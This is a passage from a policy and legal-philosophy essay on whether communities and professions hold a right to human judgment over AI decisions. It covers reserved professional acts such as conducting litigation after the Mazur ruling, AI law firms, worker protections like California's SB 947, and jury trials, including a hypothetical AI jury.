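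However, the well-off don't always want humans to make the decisions. Lévesque describes automated border checks that began as a perk for frequent fliers and let approved travellers skip the queue. The advantage of the privileged is control over which treatment they get. The claimant wants some of that control, and denying it to her in the name of equality would not reduce anyone else's.

The argument from analog privilege also supports a uniform rule more than it supports human judgment. Requiring every claimant to use the same good software would stop anyone from buying a better decision from the office. Claimants with lawyers or a confident manner might still do better if everyone had to see a caseworker, much as Huq expects them to make more use of appeals. A defender of the group right can use analog privilege to argue against unlimited individual choice, but needs the value of shared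 judgment to explain why the common rule should require humans.

### Who would pay for a compromise

Letting members choose AI is least troubling when little is at stake and the decision affects only the person choosing. Connected by Data's *AI and trust in relational public services* (2026) describes its writer booking an eye appointment by text message and not much caring whether a human had replied. But the writer lost trust in a conference's organisers when they answered a complaint with an AI-written message. Calculating rent benefit from a table is more like booking an appointment than answering a complaint. The county could let claimants choose software for this and protect those who don't by setting a maximum wait for a caseworker. To keep to that limit, taxpayers would pay for caseworkers who sometimes had too little to do.

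Individual choice works badly when a decision about one person affects other people. Two children competing for the last place at a school need the same standard, so their parents can't each choose a different judge. In the bail court, defendants would choose officers or software depending on which they expected to release them, a problem that can also arise when a defendant asks to waive a jury. Suppose officers and software would each release 70 defendants out of 100, and 60 of those would be the same people. If defendants could predict the results and choose, 80 would go free, and other people would bear any extra risk.

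The county could instead have humans decide with advice from AI. The job seekers liked this arrangement best, putting it three points ahead of having AI screen applicants before a human decided. But it wouldn't shorten the queue much, because the claimant would still wait for a caseworker. Some defendants will go to jail needlessly if officers override good advice, and if officers always follow it, the county is paying them for very little judgment. The arrangement is worthwhile only if officers have the time and authority to disagree and somebody checks whether their disagreements improve the results.

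Reserving some domains for humans would give the claimant what she wants. The county might leave benefits and routine planning to software but have people decide school placements and set the standards for bail. Much of the burden of reserving school placements would fall on parents, though the delay should be small because most children receive a place on a known date each year. If people also decided individual bail cases, the harm to defendants would be far greater, including 40 needless jailings a year. Reserving a domain is therefore easier to justify where slower or less accurate decisions do little harm.

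If the county insists on human caseworkers for benefits, it could compensate claimants for the delay. At $50 a week for eight weeks, paying 12,000 claimants would cost $4.8 million a year, or $24 for each of the 200,000 residents. This would shift the burden from the people who wait to the people who hold the right. It would also test how much residents value the right. Those who won't pay $24 a year for human judgment are in a poor position to ask a neighbour to risk her home for it. But compensation is of limited use to someone who has already been evicted, and no sum makes a needless month in jail acceptable.

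Provisional payments would be better and probably cheaper. The software could approve rent benefit the next day, and a caseworker could make the final decision within eight weeks. If caseworkers rejected 360 of the claims after eight weeks of payments at $150 a week, writing off the money would cost the county $432,000, or about $2 per resident. Caseworkers might confirm payments because they had already started, so the county would have to check that they were still judging each claim themselves. The claimant would keep her home while she waited, but the caseworker who disbelieved her last time could still make the final decision.

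## Professions and acts reserved to them

The law already overrides some people's wishes about who decides for them. A patient in Ontario can't pay an unlicensed neighbour to set her broken wrist, even if she trusts him. Setting a fracture is a reserved act, which means the law allows only members of a qualified profession to do it. Such rules have long restricted who may make certain decisions, and some legislators now use them to limit AI.

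### How a profession wins its work

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for jurisdiction, an accepted claim to deal with a certain kind of problem. Other occupations also compete for work, but professions can use abstract knowledge to solve new problems and take over new fields. A review of the book, also called *The system of professions*, gives the example of psychotherapists, who took over work from the clergy.

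Professions make and defend these claims at work, in public opinion and in law. Nnona (2006) explains in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History* that a challenger usually begins by doing the work, then tries to persuade the public that it does the work at least as well as the established profession, and finally asks legislators or courts for recognition. Psychologists, for instance, started by administering tests, used the universities to argue for a larger role in treating mental illness, and eventually won legal recognition as independent providers.

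Challengers to a profession often start with clients it neglects. English physicians concentrated on the middle and upper classes, leaving everyone else to surgeons and apothecaries, who had won a share of medical practice by the end of the nineteenth century. AI is entering the law similarly, through legal work on debts too small to be worth a lawyer's fee.

A profession can also keep legal jurisdiction over work it no longer controls in practice. If software prepares every court document and solicitors only sign, they still have their monopoly but no longer do the work it was meant to protect.

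### Two systems of reserved acts

In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities: speaking for a client in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. Legal advice is not on the list, so anyone may give it, including a company that sells a chatbot, except in areas such as immigration.

Only people authorised by an approved regulator or exempted by the Act may carry on a reserved activity. Anyone else who does so commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. An employer can also commit a crime by acting through an unauthorised employee. People may conduct their own cases, but they can't transfer that right to an unauthorised agent.

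Ontario's Regulated Health Professions Act 1991 also reserves 14 controlled acts rather than health care as a whole. They include setting fractures, giving injections, managing labour and telling a patient which disease explains her symptoms when she is likely to rely on the answer. Separate statutes set out which of these acts each profession may perform. Exceptions cover emergencies and some care within a household.

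An Ontario professional may delegate a controlled act if she follows her profession's rules. A doctor could let a trained assistant give injections, but the doctors' regulator could still discipline the doctor for choosing someone incompetent. Solicitors can also delegate a task but remain responsible for it. A long dispute arose over how closely they must supervise the person who does it.

### The Mazur litigation

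Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart refused to pay a law firm's fees of more than £50,000, and the firm hired a second firm to sue them. Peter Middleton, the second firm's head of commercial litigation, signed the particulars of claim, although he had no practising certificate. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, objected that he was conducting litigation unlawfully.

In 2025 a High Court judge held that an unauthorised person may help a solicitor conduct litigation but may not conduct it, even under a solicitor's supervision. Many firms let experienced clerks start simple debt claims, and the ruling made this practice potentially criminal.

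The Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026) reversed that decision. The judges split the statutory phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation" into two parts. The conduct of litigation is a set of tasks, such as issuing a claim, and carrying it on means directing, controlling and being responsible for those tasks. Unauthorised staff may therefore perform any of the tasks on behalf of a solicitor who remains responsible for them. The solicitor must approve some work beforehand, but for routine work, holding regular meetings and checking a sample of files may be enough. Nobody appealed further, and Coupland confirmed in *Mazur* (May 2026) that the decision stands.

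The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) then rewrote its guidance. Its *Effective supervision* accepts that a supervisor may see only a small sample of standardised, low-risk work, as long as the sample includes files on which nobody asked for help. It also describes a fictional firm whose paralegals used a template to advise clients on leases. The terms of the leases changed, but the supervising partner never checked the advice, so the firm gave wrong advice for more than five years. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports another example of poor supervision, in which a busy solicitor looked at the work of ten paralegals only every few months.

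Sampling is better at finding patterns than at finding individual mistakes. Suppose a solicitor is responsible for 5,000 claims a year and reads 100 of them, and one claim in 100 contains an error. She has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 50 faulty claims, which might lead her to look for others. But on average she reads only one of the 50.

She is responsible for all 5,000 claims but has considered only 100, and after Mazur the law requires only that she take responsibility for them. This matters less when clerks handle the other 4,900, because a person has still considered each claim, whereas perhaps nobody has if software handles them.

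### Software inside a reserved act

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. According to the SRA, the system takes a step only when the client has approved it, and it can't propose case law, which language models are prone to inventing. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces.

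Garfield has since won its first trial, for a freelance consultant whose client owed her £7,000. Its software prepared the case, including four witness statements, and a human barrister argued it at a three-hour hearing. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that users have started more than 600 claims and recovered or resolved over £500,000.

The SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. LawFairy works on immigration, where many cases depend on fixed criteria, and flags questions such as a person's credibility for human input. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) also reports that a lawyer checks the documents Garfield creates with language models. Garfield's founder, Philip Young, says the lawyer rarely changes anything, and that the human in the loop may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit."

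If Young is right, responsibility could become little more than a form of insurance. The solicitor Datoo compares the lawyer to a fuse, which absorbs a failure without directing the current. He notes that the 2007 Act doesn't specify when software stops being a solicitor's tool and starts to conduct the litigation. A solicitor might be named on the file while the software chooses each step. The SRA's guidance calls for human review of AI work but leaves firms to decide what counts as effective supervision.

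Ontario's list raises a similar problem. A chatbot that tells a user she has clinical depression may be communicating a diagnosis, which is on the list, but the legislature wrote the law in 1991 with human practitioners in mind. A court would have to decide whether the company behind the chatbot had performed that act.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. They must also review and approve any treatment plan it generates. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

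The Illinois law therefore reserves therapy itself to therapists, as well as responsibility for it. A therapist who took responsibility for everything a chatbot told her clients would still break the law, whereas a solicitor who takes responsibility for Garfield's documents can comply with the law that applies to her. The Illinois rule also restricts clients, because someone who finds it easier to confide in software, or who can't afford a therapist, may not buy AI therapy even if she understands the risks.

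Italy's Law 132/2025 sets one standard for many professions and covers judges in a separate article. Under Article 13, members of the intellectual professions, such as lawyers and accountants, may use AI only for instrumental and supporting activities, and their own intellectual work must prevail. They must also tell clients in plain language which AI systems they use.

Article 13 comes closer than the English rules to requiring a professional to exercise judgment, but it gives no way to measure whose work prevails. Suppose software drafts a 40-page contract in a minute, and a lawyer spends an hour on it and changes one clause. The software wrote nearly all the words, but the lawyer may have made the only difficult choice. A client or a disciplinary body would struggle to prove which contribution prevailed.

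### What workers' organisations have won

Workers without a licensed monopoly have used contracts and employment law instead. The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on AI in its agreement with the studios. Under the agreement, text written by AI does not count as literary material or source material, so a studio can't give a writer an AI-generated script and pay her less on the ground that she is only adapting existing work. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to use it and must tell them if it gives them AI-generated material.

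The agreement protects writers' pay and credit more directly than it protects human authorship, since it doesn't stop a studio from generating text. It ran until 1 May 2026, so writers had to bargain over these terms again for the next contract.

A union can also keep technology out without a contract or statute, for as long as it can credibly threaten the employer. Bhorat's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* describes how the South African retailer Pick n Pay dropped a trial of self-checkout machines in 2016 after the country's largest union federation threatened a boycott.

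In California, unions sponsored SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from July 2027. As SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result with other information. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill lists possible sources, including managers' evaluations, the worker's own output and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result, the employer may not use it.

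A duty to corroborate a recommendation requires the reviewer to look for other evidence. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a packer because his scanner was idle for 90 minutes. A supervisor who merely approves the recommendation may look only at the idle time. If she has to corroborate it, she must also look into what he was doing, and she might discover that he was helping an injured colleague. His personnel file may not give her independent evidence if it consists mostly of warnings from the same system.

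An option to override automated decisions can have little effect in practice. Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at its Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year, out of a staff of about 2,500. Its lawyer wrote that the system generated dismissals without input from supervisors, while the company said that supervisors could override them. SB 947 would require a human to corroborate such dismissals, but the penalty is at most $500 per violation. An employer that made 300 of them without corroboration would owe at most $150,000 if each counted as one violation.

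SB 947 also gives workers little control. They receive notice only after the decision, because the bill dropped an earlier proposal for advance notice. They can't sue under the bill, and only the government can enforce their protection, so a choice theorist would doubt that they have a right at all.

### Whose right a reserved act protects

Professionals benefit from having work reserved to them, but the usual justification is that the public benefits too. Smyth's *What is a Profession?* describes a functionalist theory that professional autonomy serves the public interest. The sociologist Eliot Freidson gives a less flattering account, which *Boundary work and social closure* uses to help explain how medicine secured "market shelter", or protection from competition.

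If a profession can hold a group right at all, one way to tell who holds a given right is to ask who can give it up. Solicitors could vote unanimously to let anyone conduct litigation, but doing so without authorisation would remain a crime until Parliament changed the Act. The Act's stated objectives include access to justice and the interests of consumers as well as a strong legal profession. This makes solicitors look like trustees, who hold a privilege for the benefit of others and should lose it if it stops serving those people.

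The public has sometimes taken such a privilege back. After Arizona's supreme court restricted who could prepare legal documents, voters chose by more than four to one in 1962 to let estate agents and title insurance companies prepare those for house sales. The vote would have wronged the lawyers if they had held the monopoly in their own right, but not if they held it for the public, who could end the arrangement when it no longer suited them.

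The writers' union can trade its AI terms for higher pay without asking viewers, and it doesn't have to show that human scripts are better. But a single writer can't waive the agreement's minimum terms, since that would let studios hire whoever asked for the least. Writers therefore control their protection as a group and use it openly in their own interest. This protection is a clearer example of a right held by an occupation than any of the reserved acts, but it binds only the companies that signed the contract.

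A licensed profession is harder to describe as a trustee when it helps set the terms of the trust. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, argued in Mazur for strict limits on what unauthorised staff could do. Such limits would have protected solicitors from cheaper competitors, but would also have raised firms' costs and exposed many solicitors to prosecution. The legal executives' institute argued for wider delegation, which helped its own members, and a network of law centres supported it. Each organisation could connect its position to the public interest, so neither their motives nor their arguments show who the right belongs to.

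A better test is whether the reservation would still be justified if the profession gained nothing from it. If AI therapy proved safer and more effective than human therapy, therapists acting as trustees would have to support changing the Illinois law, unless the public had some other reason to want human therapists. Therapists defending a right of their own could oppose the change even if that left their clients worse off.

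### The monopoly objection

Economists have long objected that licensing lets members of an occupation limit competition and charge more. *Occupational Licensing* (2015), a White House report, reviewed the research and found higher prices under stricter licensing in nine of 11 studies, but better quality in only two of 12. Estimated price increases ranged from 3% to 16%.

Rules that restrict entry to protect clients from bad representation can also leave some people with no professional help. Garfield's founder says the consultant who was owed £7,000 couldn't afford lawyers and would have had no case without the software.

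The choice of reserved acts may not reflect risk. Nelson quotes Stephen Mayson, a professor who has studied the 2007 Act, describing the six reserved legal activities as "historical anachronisms" that often emerged from political bargaining. Administering an oath is reserved but most legal advice is not, even though someone can lose her home because of bad advice.

Defenders of licensing can answer that quality is hard to measure and that the effect of a new requirement depends on what was already required. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that American laws that began to require licences for midwives in the early twentieth century reduced deaths among mothers. A first requirement that midwives be competent may save lives even if adding another year of training to an established profession does little.

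These studies concern which humans may do the work. None compares licensed people with capable software, so they can't show how much a rule against AI would raise prices. The increase could be much greater than 16%, since copying software costs a company far less than training another lawyer. If the software is also more accurate, defenders of the rule can no longer justify it by quality and have to argue for the value of having a person judge and answer for the result.

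That value must justify what people pay for it. At £200 an hour, a solicitor's six-minute check adds £20 to each claim. That is about 0.3% of the consultant's £7,000, which she might happily pay for reassurance, but two thirds of Garfield's smallest claims, which are around £30. If the solicitor reads only a sample, small claims stay affordable, but most claims go out with no human judgment.

The objection is more serious when a profession controls public decisions. Suppose only licensed bail officers could decide bail in the county, and their association set the entrance examination. By passing few candidates, the association could raise officers' pay and make defendants wait longer in jail. Residents can reduce this danger by keeping control of entry and pay. That is a reason to give the right to the residents and have the officers carry it out for them.

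### From clients to a county

Reserved acts are useful mainly because they are precise. Ontario, for example, reserves communicating a diagnosis but not every conversation about health. The county could similarly reserve for people the order to jail a defendant and the decision about how much weight siblings get in school placements, and let software forecast court attendance and calculate rent benefit. Officials and vendors would then know in advance what they could not automate.

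A precise rule can reserve too little, though. If it reserves only the final order to an officer, software can choose the evidence, write the reasons and recommend the result before she signs. The county would follow the rule in every case and still transfer all of these decisions to software. To prevent this, it would also have to reserve enough of the earlier work for the officer to form her own view.

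Named responsibility would also be useful in public offices, but it needs a cap on how many decisions one person may answer for. If the county's 100 officers each worked 1,600 hours a year, they had an average of four hours for each of the 40,000 decisions. If ten officers answered for the same decisions after automation, they would have 24 minutes for each. That may be enough for a decision about a garden shed, but it is very little for a disputed bail case. The county could set a lower cap for bail cases and require officers to find support for their decisions outside the software's recommendation, as SB 947 does for dismissals.

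Reserving acts to a profession can also help preserve skill, but only if its members perform those acts themselves. A solicitor who supervises thousands of AI-prepared claims may remain fully responsible for them while the next generation of solicitors never learns to prepare one.

Other protections don't transfer so easily. A client who dislikes her solicitor can hire another or conduct her own case, but a defendant can't choose a different bail court or decide his own bail. A legislature can also stop reserving an act, so residents would still lack an immunity against their own government.

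Another difference is that professions admit people for their competence, whereas residents share in a county's decisions because they belong to it. Requiring a licence excludes most residents. If the county reserved every bail decision to a dozen highly trained officers, the other 199,988 residents might have no more part in those decisions than they had under the software.

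## The jury as a right of the community

A jury lets ordinary residents make a serious public decision without a licence. In an American criminal trial, usually twelve people hear the evidence and decide whether the defendant is guilty, and no judge can overturn an acquittal. This makes the jury the closest existing practice to a community's right to judge for itself. But lawyers disagree about whether the right to a jury belongs to the community or to the defendant, and nearly all defendants now give it up.

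### Two clauses about juries

The U.S. Constitution covers criminal juries in two places. Article III (1787) provides that "the Trial of all Crimes, except in Cases of Impeachment, shall be by Jury," without naming anyone as the holder of a right. The Sixth Amendment (1791) lists protections that "the accused shall enjoy" in a criminal case, among them an impartial jury and a trial that is speedy and public. This wording makes the jury sound like a right of the defendant.

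The legal scholar Laura Appleman argues in *The Lost Meaning of the Jury Trial Right* (2009) that the jury clauses of Article III and the Sixth Amendment both protected the local community's right to judge and punish its own members. She reads the amendment as a restatement of Article III and thinks lawyers came to treat the jury as the defendant's right only later.

Some of her evidence comes from where early state constitutions placed the jury. New Jersey's constitution of 1776 gave defendants a right to witnesses and counsel in one article and preserved trial by jury in another. North Carolina's also kept defendants' rights separate from trial by jury, and allowed only a unanimous jury to convict a freeman.

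The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the draft Constitution, provide stronger evidence. One, writing as Centinel, said that jury trial "preserves in the hands of the people" their proper share in the administration of justice. The Federal Farmer, another pseudonymous writer, thought juries gave the people at large rightful control over the courts. Both described a power of the public more than a protection for people accused of crimes.

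Anti-Federalists also wanted jurors to come from the vicinage, meaning the neighbourhood of the crime, whereas Article III required only a trial in the same state. James Madison proposed a jury of the vicinage, but the Senate rejected it, and the Sixth Amendment refers to the state and district instead. Appleman takes this dispute as a sign that people cared which community judged.

If the right to a jury belongs to the community, as Appleman argues, a defendant who waives it gives up something that isn't his. She accepts that her reading, taken to the extreme, would end guilty pleas, but she herself proposes abolishing bench trials, in which a judge decides without a jury.

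### Objections to the history

Some of Appleman's readings are strained. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 lists a jury trial among the things to which "a man hath a right" when the state prosecutes him. Appleman separates it from the rest of the list because a comma and the word "and" come before it. She also suggests that "shall enjoy" gives the accused less than full possession of the right. But the same words introduce the right to a speedy and public trial, which she accepts belongs to the accused.

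Abraham Holmes, an Anti-Federalist in Massachusetts, worried that jurors from elsewhere would be unable to judge the character of the accused. His concern supports both the community's claim to the jury and the accused's, because a local jury keeps judgment in the community and also protects a man whose neighbours know him to be honest.

In *Patton v. United States* (1930), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the view that the jury is a right of the community. Justice Sutherland wrote that the English and colonial record would be searched "in vain" for evidence that the jury was part of the structure of government rather than a privilege of the accused. That claim is hard to accept after reading Centinel and the Federal Farmer. The Court was more careful in *Singer v. United States* (1965). It acknowledged that some framers, including Alexander Hamilton, apparently thought the Constitution made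 juries the only way to determine guilt, but it concluded that Article III was clearly meant to protect the accused from oppression by the government.

The founders probably valued the jury for both reasons. This supports a weaker conclusion than Appleman draws, because a right can exist partly for the public's sake and still belong to one person. Joseph Raz saw a journalist's right to protect her sources this way. The founders also had a narrow idea of the community. Roger Sherman's draft amendment, for example, would have limited juries to men who owned land.

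### Who may give up a jury

American courts were once reluctant to let defendants give up a jury. In 1858, a New York murder defendant named Cancemi agreed to continue with eleven jurors, who convicted him. The state's highest court reversed the conviction because the public had an interest in preserving citizens' lives and liberties. That interest concerned what happened to Cancemi rather than who judged him.

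The defendants in Patton were on trial for conspiring to bribe a Prohibition agent when a juror fell seriously ill. Both sides and the judge agreed to continue with eleven jurors, who convicted the defendants the next day. The defendants then argued that they had no power to agree to this. The Supreme Court treated giving up one juror as the same in principle as giving up all twelve. It held that defendants could waive a jury because the Constitution guaranteed it to the accused and did not make it part of the frame of government. But the Court considered the jury so important that it also required the consent of the prosecution and the trial court.

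In Singer, a man accused of using the mail to cheat amateur songwriters offered to give up his jury to save time. The judge was willing, but the prosecution refused, and a jury convicted him on 29 of 30 counts. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the power to waive a right doesn't include a right to its opposite. A defendant who can waive a public trial, for instance, has no right to insist on a private one.

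The consent rule is some evidence of who holds the right. Suppose the prosecutor speaks for the community and the two sides disagree about who should decide the case.

| Who holds the right | Defendant wants a judge, prosecutor wants a jury | Defendant wants a jury, prosecutor wants a judge |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant alone | Judge | Jury |
| The community alone | Jury | Judge |
| Both | Jury | Jury |

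The federal rule produces the results in the last row because either side can insist on a jury, even if the other would prefer a judge. A choice theorist, who assigns a right to whoever controls the duty, could conclude that the defendant and the community each have a right to a jury.

The Court justified the rule differently, saying that the government, as a party to the case, has a legitimate interest in the kind of trial most likely to produce a fair result. Prosecutors don't have to explain why they refuse consent, and may refuse simply because a jury seems more likely to convict. In 1965, Connecticut and Illinois let the defendant make the choice without the prosecutor's consent. The rule is therefore consistent with a community right but doesn't establish one.

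### Jurors and citizens

Potential jurors also have a right of their own. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), a white defendant objected when the prosecutor removed Black potential jurors. The Supreme Court held that although nobody has a right to sit on a particular jury, everyone has a right not to be excluded from one because of race. It also let the defendant enforce that right for the excluded jurors, since they had little reason to sue over a few days of jury service.

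The right in *Powers* is an individual right to equal treatment. If a state abolished juries for everyone, it would exclude nobody because of race, and potential jurors would have no grounds for complaint under *Powers*. Similarly, Andrei Marmor's right to an equal share of existing political power would not be violated if everyone lost that power equally.

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who toured the United States in the 1830s, gave a reason to oppose abolition itself. In *Democracy in America* (1835), he argued that the jury is above all a political institution, because whoever punishes criminals is the real master of society. A people therefore governs by serving on juries, much as it does by voting. Tocqueville also called the jury a free public school. He was certain that civil juries benefited the jurors, though he wasn't sure that they helped the parties to a lawsuit.

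His argument about power supports the group right better than his argument about education. If jurors mainly need practice in judging, they could get it from mock trials while software decided the real ones. Defendants could also object to having their trials used to educate jurors. But a mock jury doesn't control whom the state punishes, and its members don't have to answer for the result.

### How guilty pleas replaced trials

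Most American criminal defendants never go before a jury. Appleman, in *Defending the Jury*, put the share of criminal indictments that end in a guilty plea at about 95% in 2015. In federal courts in 2022, about 90% of nearly 72,000 defendants pleaded guilty, according to the Pew Research Center. Prosecutors or courts dropped most of the other cases, and only 2.3% of defendants went to trial.

An example with invented numbers shows why people plead guilty. A defendant has a 60% chance of conviction at trial and would get ten years if convicted, so her expected sentence is six years. If the prosecutor offers three years for a guilty plea, she has good reason to accept, even if she is innocent.

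Suppose that her court has 1,000 defendants a year and can hold 50 jury trials, so it relies on the other 950 pleading guilty. If another 150 insisted on trials, the prosecutor would have to drop cases or make better offers, which would help all the defendants. But a defendant who refuses a plea offer on her own risks ten years in prison and has almost no effect on the offers other people get. As with the 100 offices that delegate to AI, each choice is sensible, but together they may lead to a result that few people wanted.

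When a case ends in a guilty plea, residents who might have served as jurors lose their part in it without being asked. The prosecutor and the court are supposed to protect the public's interest, but a plea saves both of them time. Patton's requirement that both consent before a defendant waives a jury has the same weakness.

Jury trials can become rare even without plea bargains. In 1809, Maryland began to encourage defendants to choose trial by a judge instead of a jury. Any defendant who asked could still have a jury, but by 1924 judges sitting alone tried more than 90% of the cases that went to trial in Baltimore's criminal court, as the government's lawyers pointed out in Patton.

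The concern about guilty pleas is with cases where guilt is open to doubt and the defendant pleads guilty because a trial is too risky. When a shoplifter admits what a camera recorded, the plea is no loss to the community, because jurors would have little to decide. It would also be cruel to make a defendant who wants to confess wait for a public trial so that her neighbours can practise judging.

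To keep a right that its members can waive individually, a community should therefore limit how much they gain by waiving it. If the law let a plea reduce a sentence by at most a third, the lowest offer the defendant facing ten years could get would be six years and eight months. That is worse than the six years she expects from a trial, so she might well choose the jury. A prosecutor could get around the limit by reducing the charge, and more trials would mean longer waits. But unlike a ban, the limit would still let her plead guilty.

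People who don't benefit from a waiver could also be the ones who decide whether to accept it. Appleman proposes a "plea jury" that would involve local residents in handling guilty pleas. She also wants residents to have some part in bail decisions, because conditions in local jails are often so bad that pretrial detention amounts to punishment. In the invented county, such a panel could decide disputed bail cases or set the standard that software applies.

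The same danger would arise if the county let each claimant choose between a caseworker and faster software. Individual choice is compatible with a group right only if something else, such as a yearly quota of cases that officers must decide, maintains a minimum of human judgment.

### The dispute in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the government has tried to restrict jury trials directly. The Crown Court, which uses juries, had nearly 81,000 cases waiting in June 2026 (The Irish Times, *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash*, 2026), about twice the level before the pandemic (Anderson, *Court reform and the future of jury trials*, 2026).

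Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge, reviewed the criminal courts for the government in 2025. He recommended that a judge and two magistrates, who are usually trained volunteers, replace the jury in cases with a likely sentence of three years or less. He also recommended trial by a judge alone for some serious and complex cases, such as frauds. JUSTICE, a law reform charity that strongly opposes restrictions on juries, points out that the government's Courts and Tribunals Bill went further, because it would also end a defendant's right to choose the Crown Court for "either-way" offences, such as theft, which can be tried in a magistrates' court or the Crown Court.

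The Jury Alliance, a campaign group, calls juries a vital check on the government, and claims in *No Juries, No Justice* that no jury will convict someone under an unjust law. That claim is far too strong, because juries have convicted many people under unjust laws. The Green MP Siân Berry made a more careful objection in Hansard's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* (2026), accusing the government of effectively abolishing "jury equity", a jury's power to acquit on grounds of conscience even when the law and evidence point to guilt.

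Juries have used this power to refuse to apply unjust laws, but also to deny protection to people their members despised. In Mississippi in 1955, an all-white jury acquitted two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old. The men later admitted to the killing in a magazine.

In October 2026, the government dropped its plan for judge-only trials in cases with a likely sentence of under three years. Parliament's Justice Committee had concluded that ministers should have given firmer evidence that such trials would save time, according to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*. The rest of the bill went ahead and reached report stage in the House of Lords on 1 December, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). It had not become law by 5 December.

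The remaining bill would still reduce the number of jury trials. Magistrates need a defendant's consent to try an either-way case, and clause 1 would remove that requirement, as an opposition MP explained in Hansard's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Third sitting)*. The change would affect Black defendants more than white defendants. In 2022, 26% of Black defendants chose the Crown Court, compared with 15% of white defendants, according to Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have ‘far-reaching’ effect on race relations*. The Justice Committee warned that the change could increase mistrust of the courts among Black people.

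It might also wrong the community, but this is less clear. Most magistrates are local volunteers, so a case that moves to them often stays with lay people, although they applied for the role rather than being chosen at random. Trial by a judge alone removes residents from the decision entirely. A defender of the community's right therefore has a stronger objection to the plan the government dropped than to moving cases to magistrates.

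The episode also shows how little legal protection the English jury has. Opposition from lawyers and MPs stopped the plan, but a later Parliament could pass it by an ordinary majority. The U.S. Supreme Court held in Patton that Congress may not destroy or reduce the essential features of a jury trial. Americans therefore have an immunity that the English lack against the legislature abolishing the jury. Defendants can still give up a jury, however, and Americans hold very few trials.

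### A more accurate AI jury

Ministers kept the plan for judge-only trials in long, complex fraud cases because of the personal and financial burdens on jurors, Law360 reported in *Gov't Keeps Judge-Only Trials For Complex Fraud Cases*. AI jurors would remove those burdens too. In October 2025, the University of North Carolina's law school held a mock robbery trial in which ChatGPT, Grok and Claude served as the jury. The models followed the trial through a transcript and then deliberated. One staged case is weak evidence of how accurate such a jury would be, and current models are more capable than those used.

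Suppose a county holds 200 criminal trials a year. Human juries wrongly convict six people, and AI juries would wrongly convict two without wrongly acquitting more. If the right to a jury belongs only to the defendant and exists to give him a fair and accurate trial, the AI jury appears to serve that purpose better.

If the community also has a right to take part in the decision, accurate verdicts aren't enough. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed six-person juries because it thought they could still serve the purposes of a jury, which it said included the community's participation and shared responsibility for the verdict. Three AI models can't serve those two purposes, however good their verdicts are.

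Legislators leave some questions in the criminal law open because they expect jurors to answer them. A supporter of AI juries could reply that residents still take part through their representatives, who write the law that the software applies, but that law does not answer these questions. For example, a man who hits a burglar with a lamp has a defence if he used reasonable force, and no statute settles how hard a frightened person may reasonably hit. The verdict partly sets the standard, so accuracy is difficult even to define here. If software gives the answer, the company that trained it has helped to decide what the county counts as reasonable.

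An AI jury that always follows the law also removes jury equity, the community's power to show mercy by acquitting against the law. If the software can acquit in this way, its designers have to decide when it should, and the defendant's neighbours have no say.

Replacing human juries with AI would therefore violate the community's right, if it has one, even if the verdicts were better. But the replacement could still be justified overall, because human juries would send four more innocent people to prison each year. As with the bail defendants, those people's right to liberty would come first if the county had to choose between the two kinds of jury.

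The county could instead require a human jury for every conviction and have software review those convictions afterwards. Suppose the software flags five of the six wrongful convictions, along with ten sound ones, and new juries hear those 15 cases and see the software's reasons. If they acquit four of the five innocent defendants and convict the other 11 defendants again, two wrongful convictions remain, the same number as with AI juries. The county pays for 15 extra trials, and some innocent people wait longer for their release, but residents still decide whom to punish.

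This arrangement works because the software can only help defendants. Letting software reverse acquittals would be harder to justify, since the community would lose its power to refuse to punish someone.

A defendant might still prefer an AI jury, perhaps because it could give a verdict this week and a human jury couldn't sit until next year. Under the reasoning in Singer, his power to waive a human jury wouldn't entitle him to an AI one. The county could offer one anyway, but if many defendants accepted, human juries there could become as rare as they were in Baltimore in 1924.

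### Conscripts, bias and mistakes

A critic can object that the jury is a poor model for a community's right because the state forces people to serve. A group can't hold a collective right against its own members, so a juror's duty can't come from the community's right. The duty is better explained by the defendant's claim to a trial. The state has to meet that claim, and it assigns the work by lot, much as it spreads the cost of courts through taxes.

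Jury service is usually a small burden. With 200 trials a year and twelve jurors in each, the county needs 2,400 jurors from about 140,000 eligible adults, so the average resident would serve once in 58 years. But a six-month fraud trial is a heavy burden for someone who is self-employed. Better pay and a limit on the length of service would help, and the judge-only exception for such trials may be reasonable if it stays narrow. At this rate many residents would never serve, which weakens large claims about how much juries educate the public.

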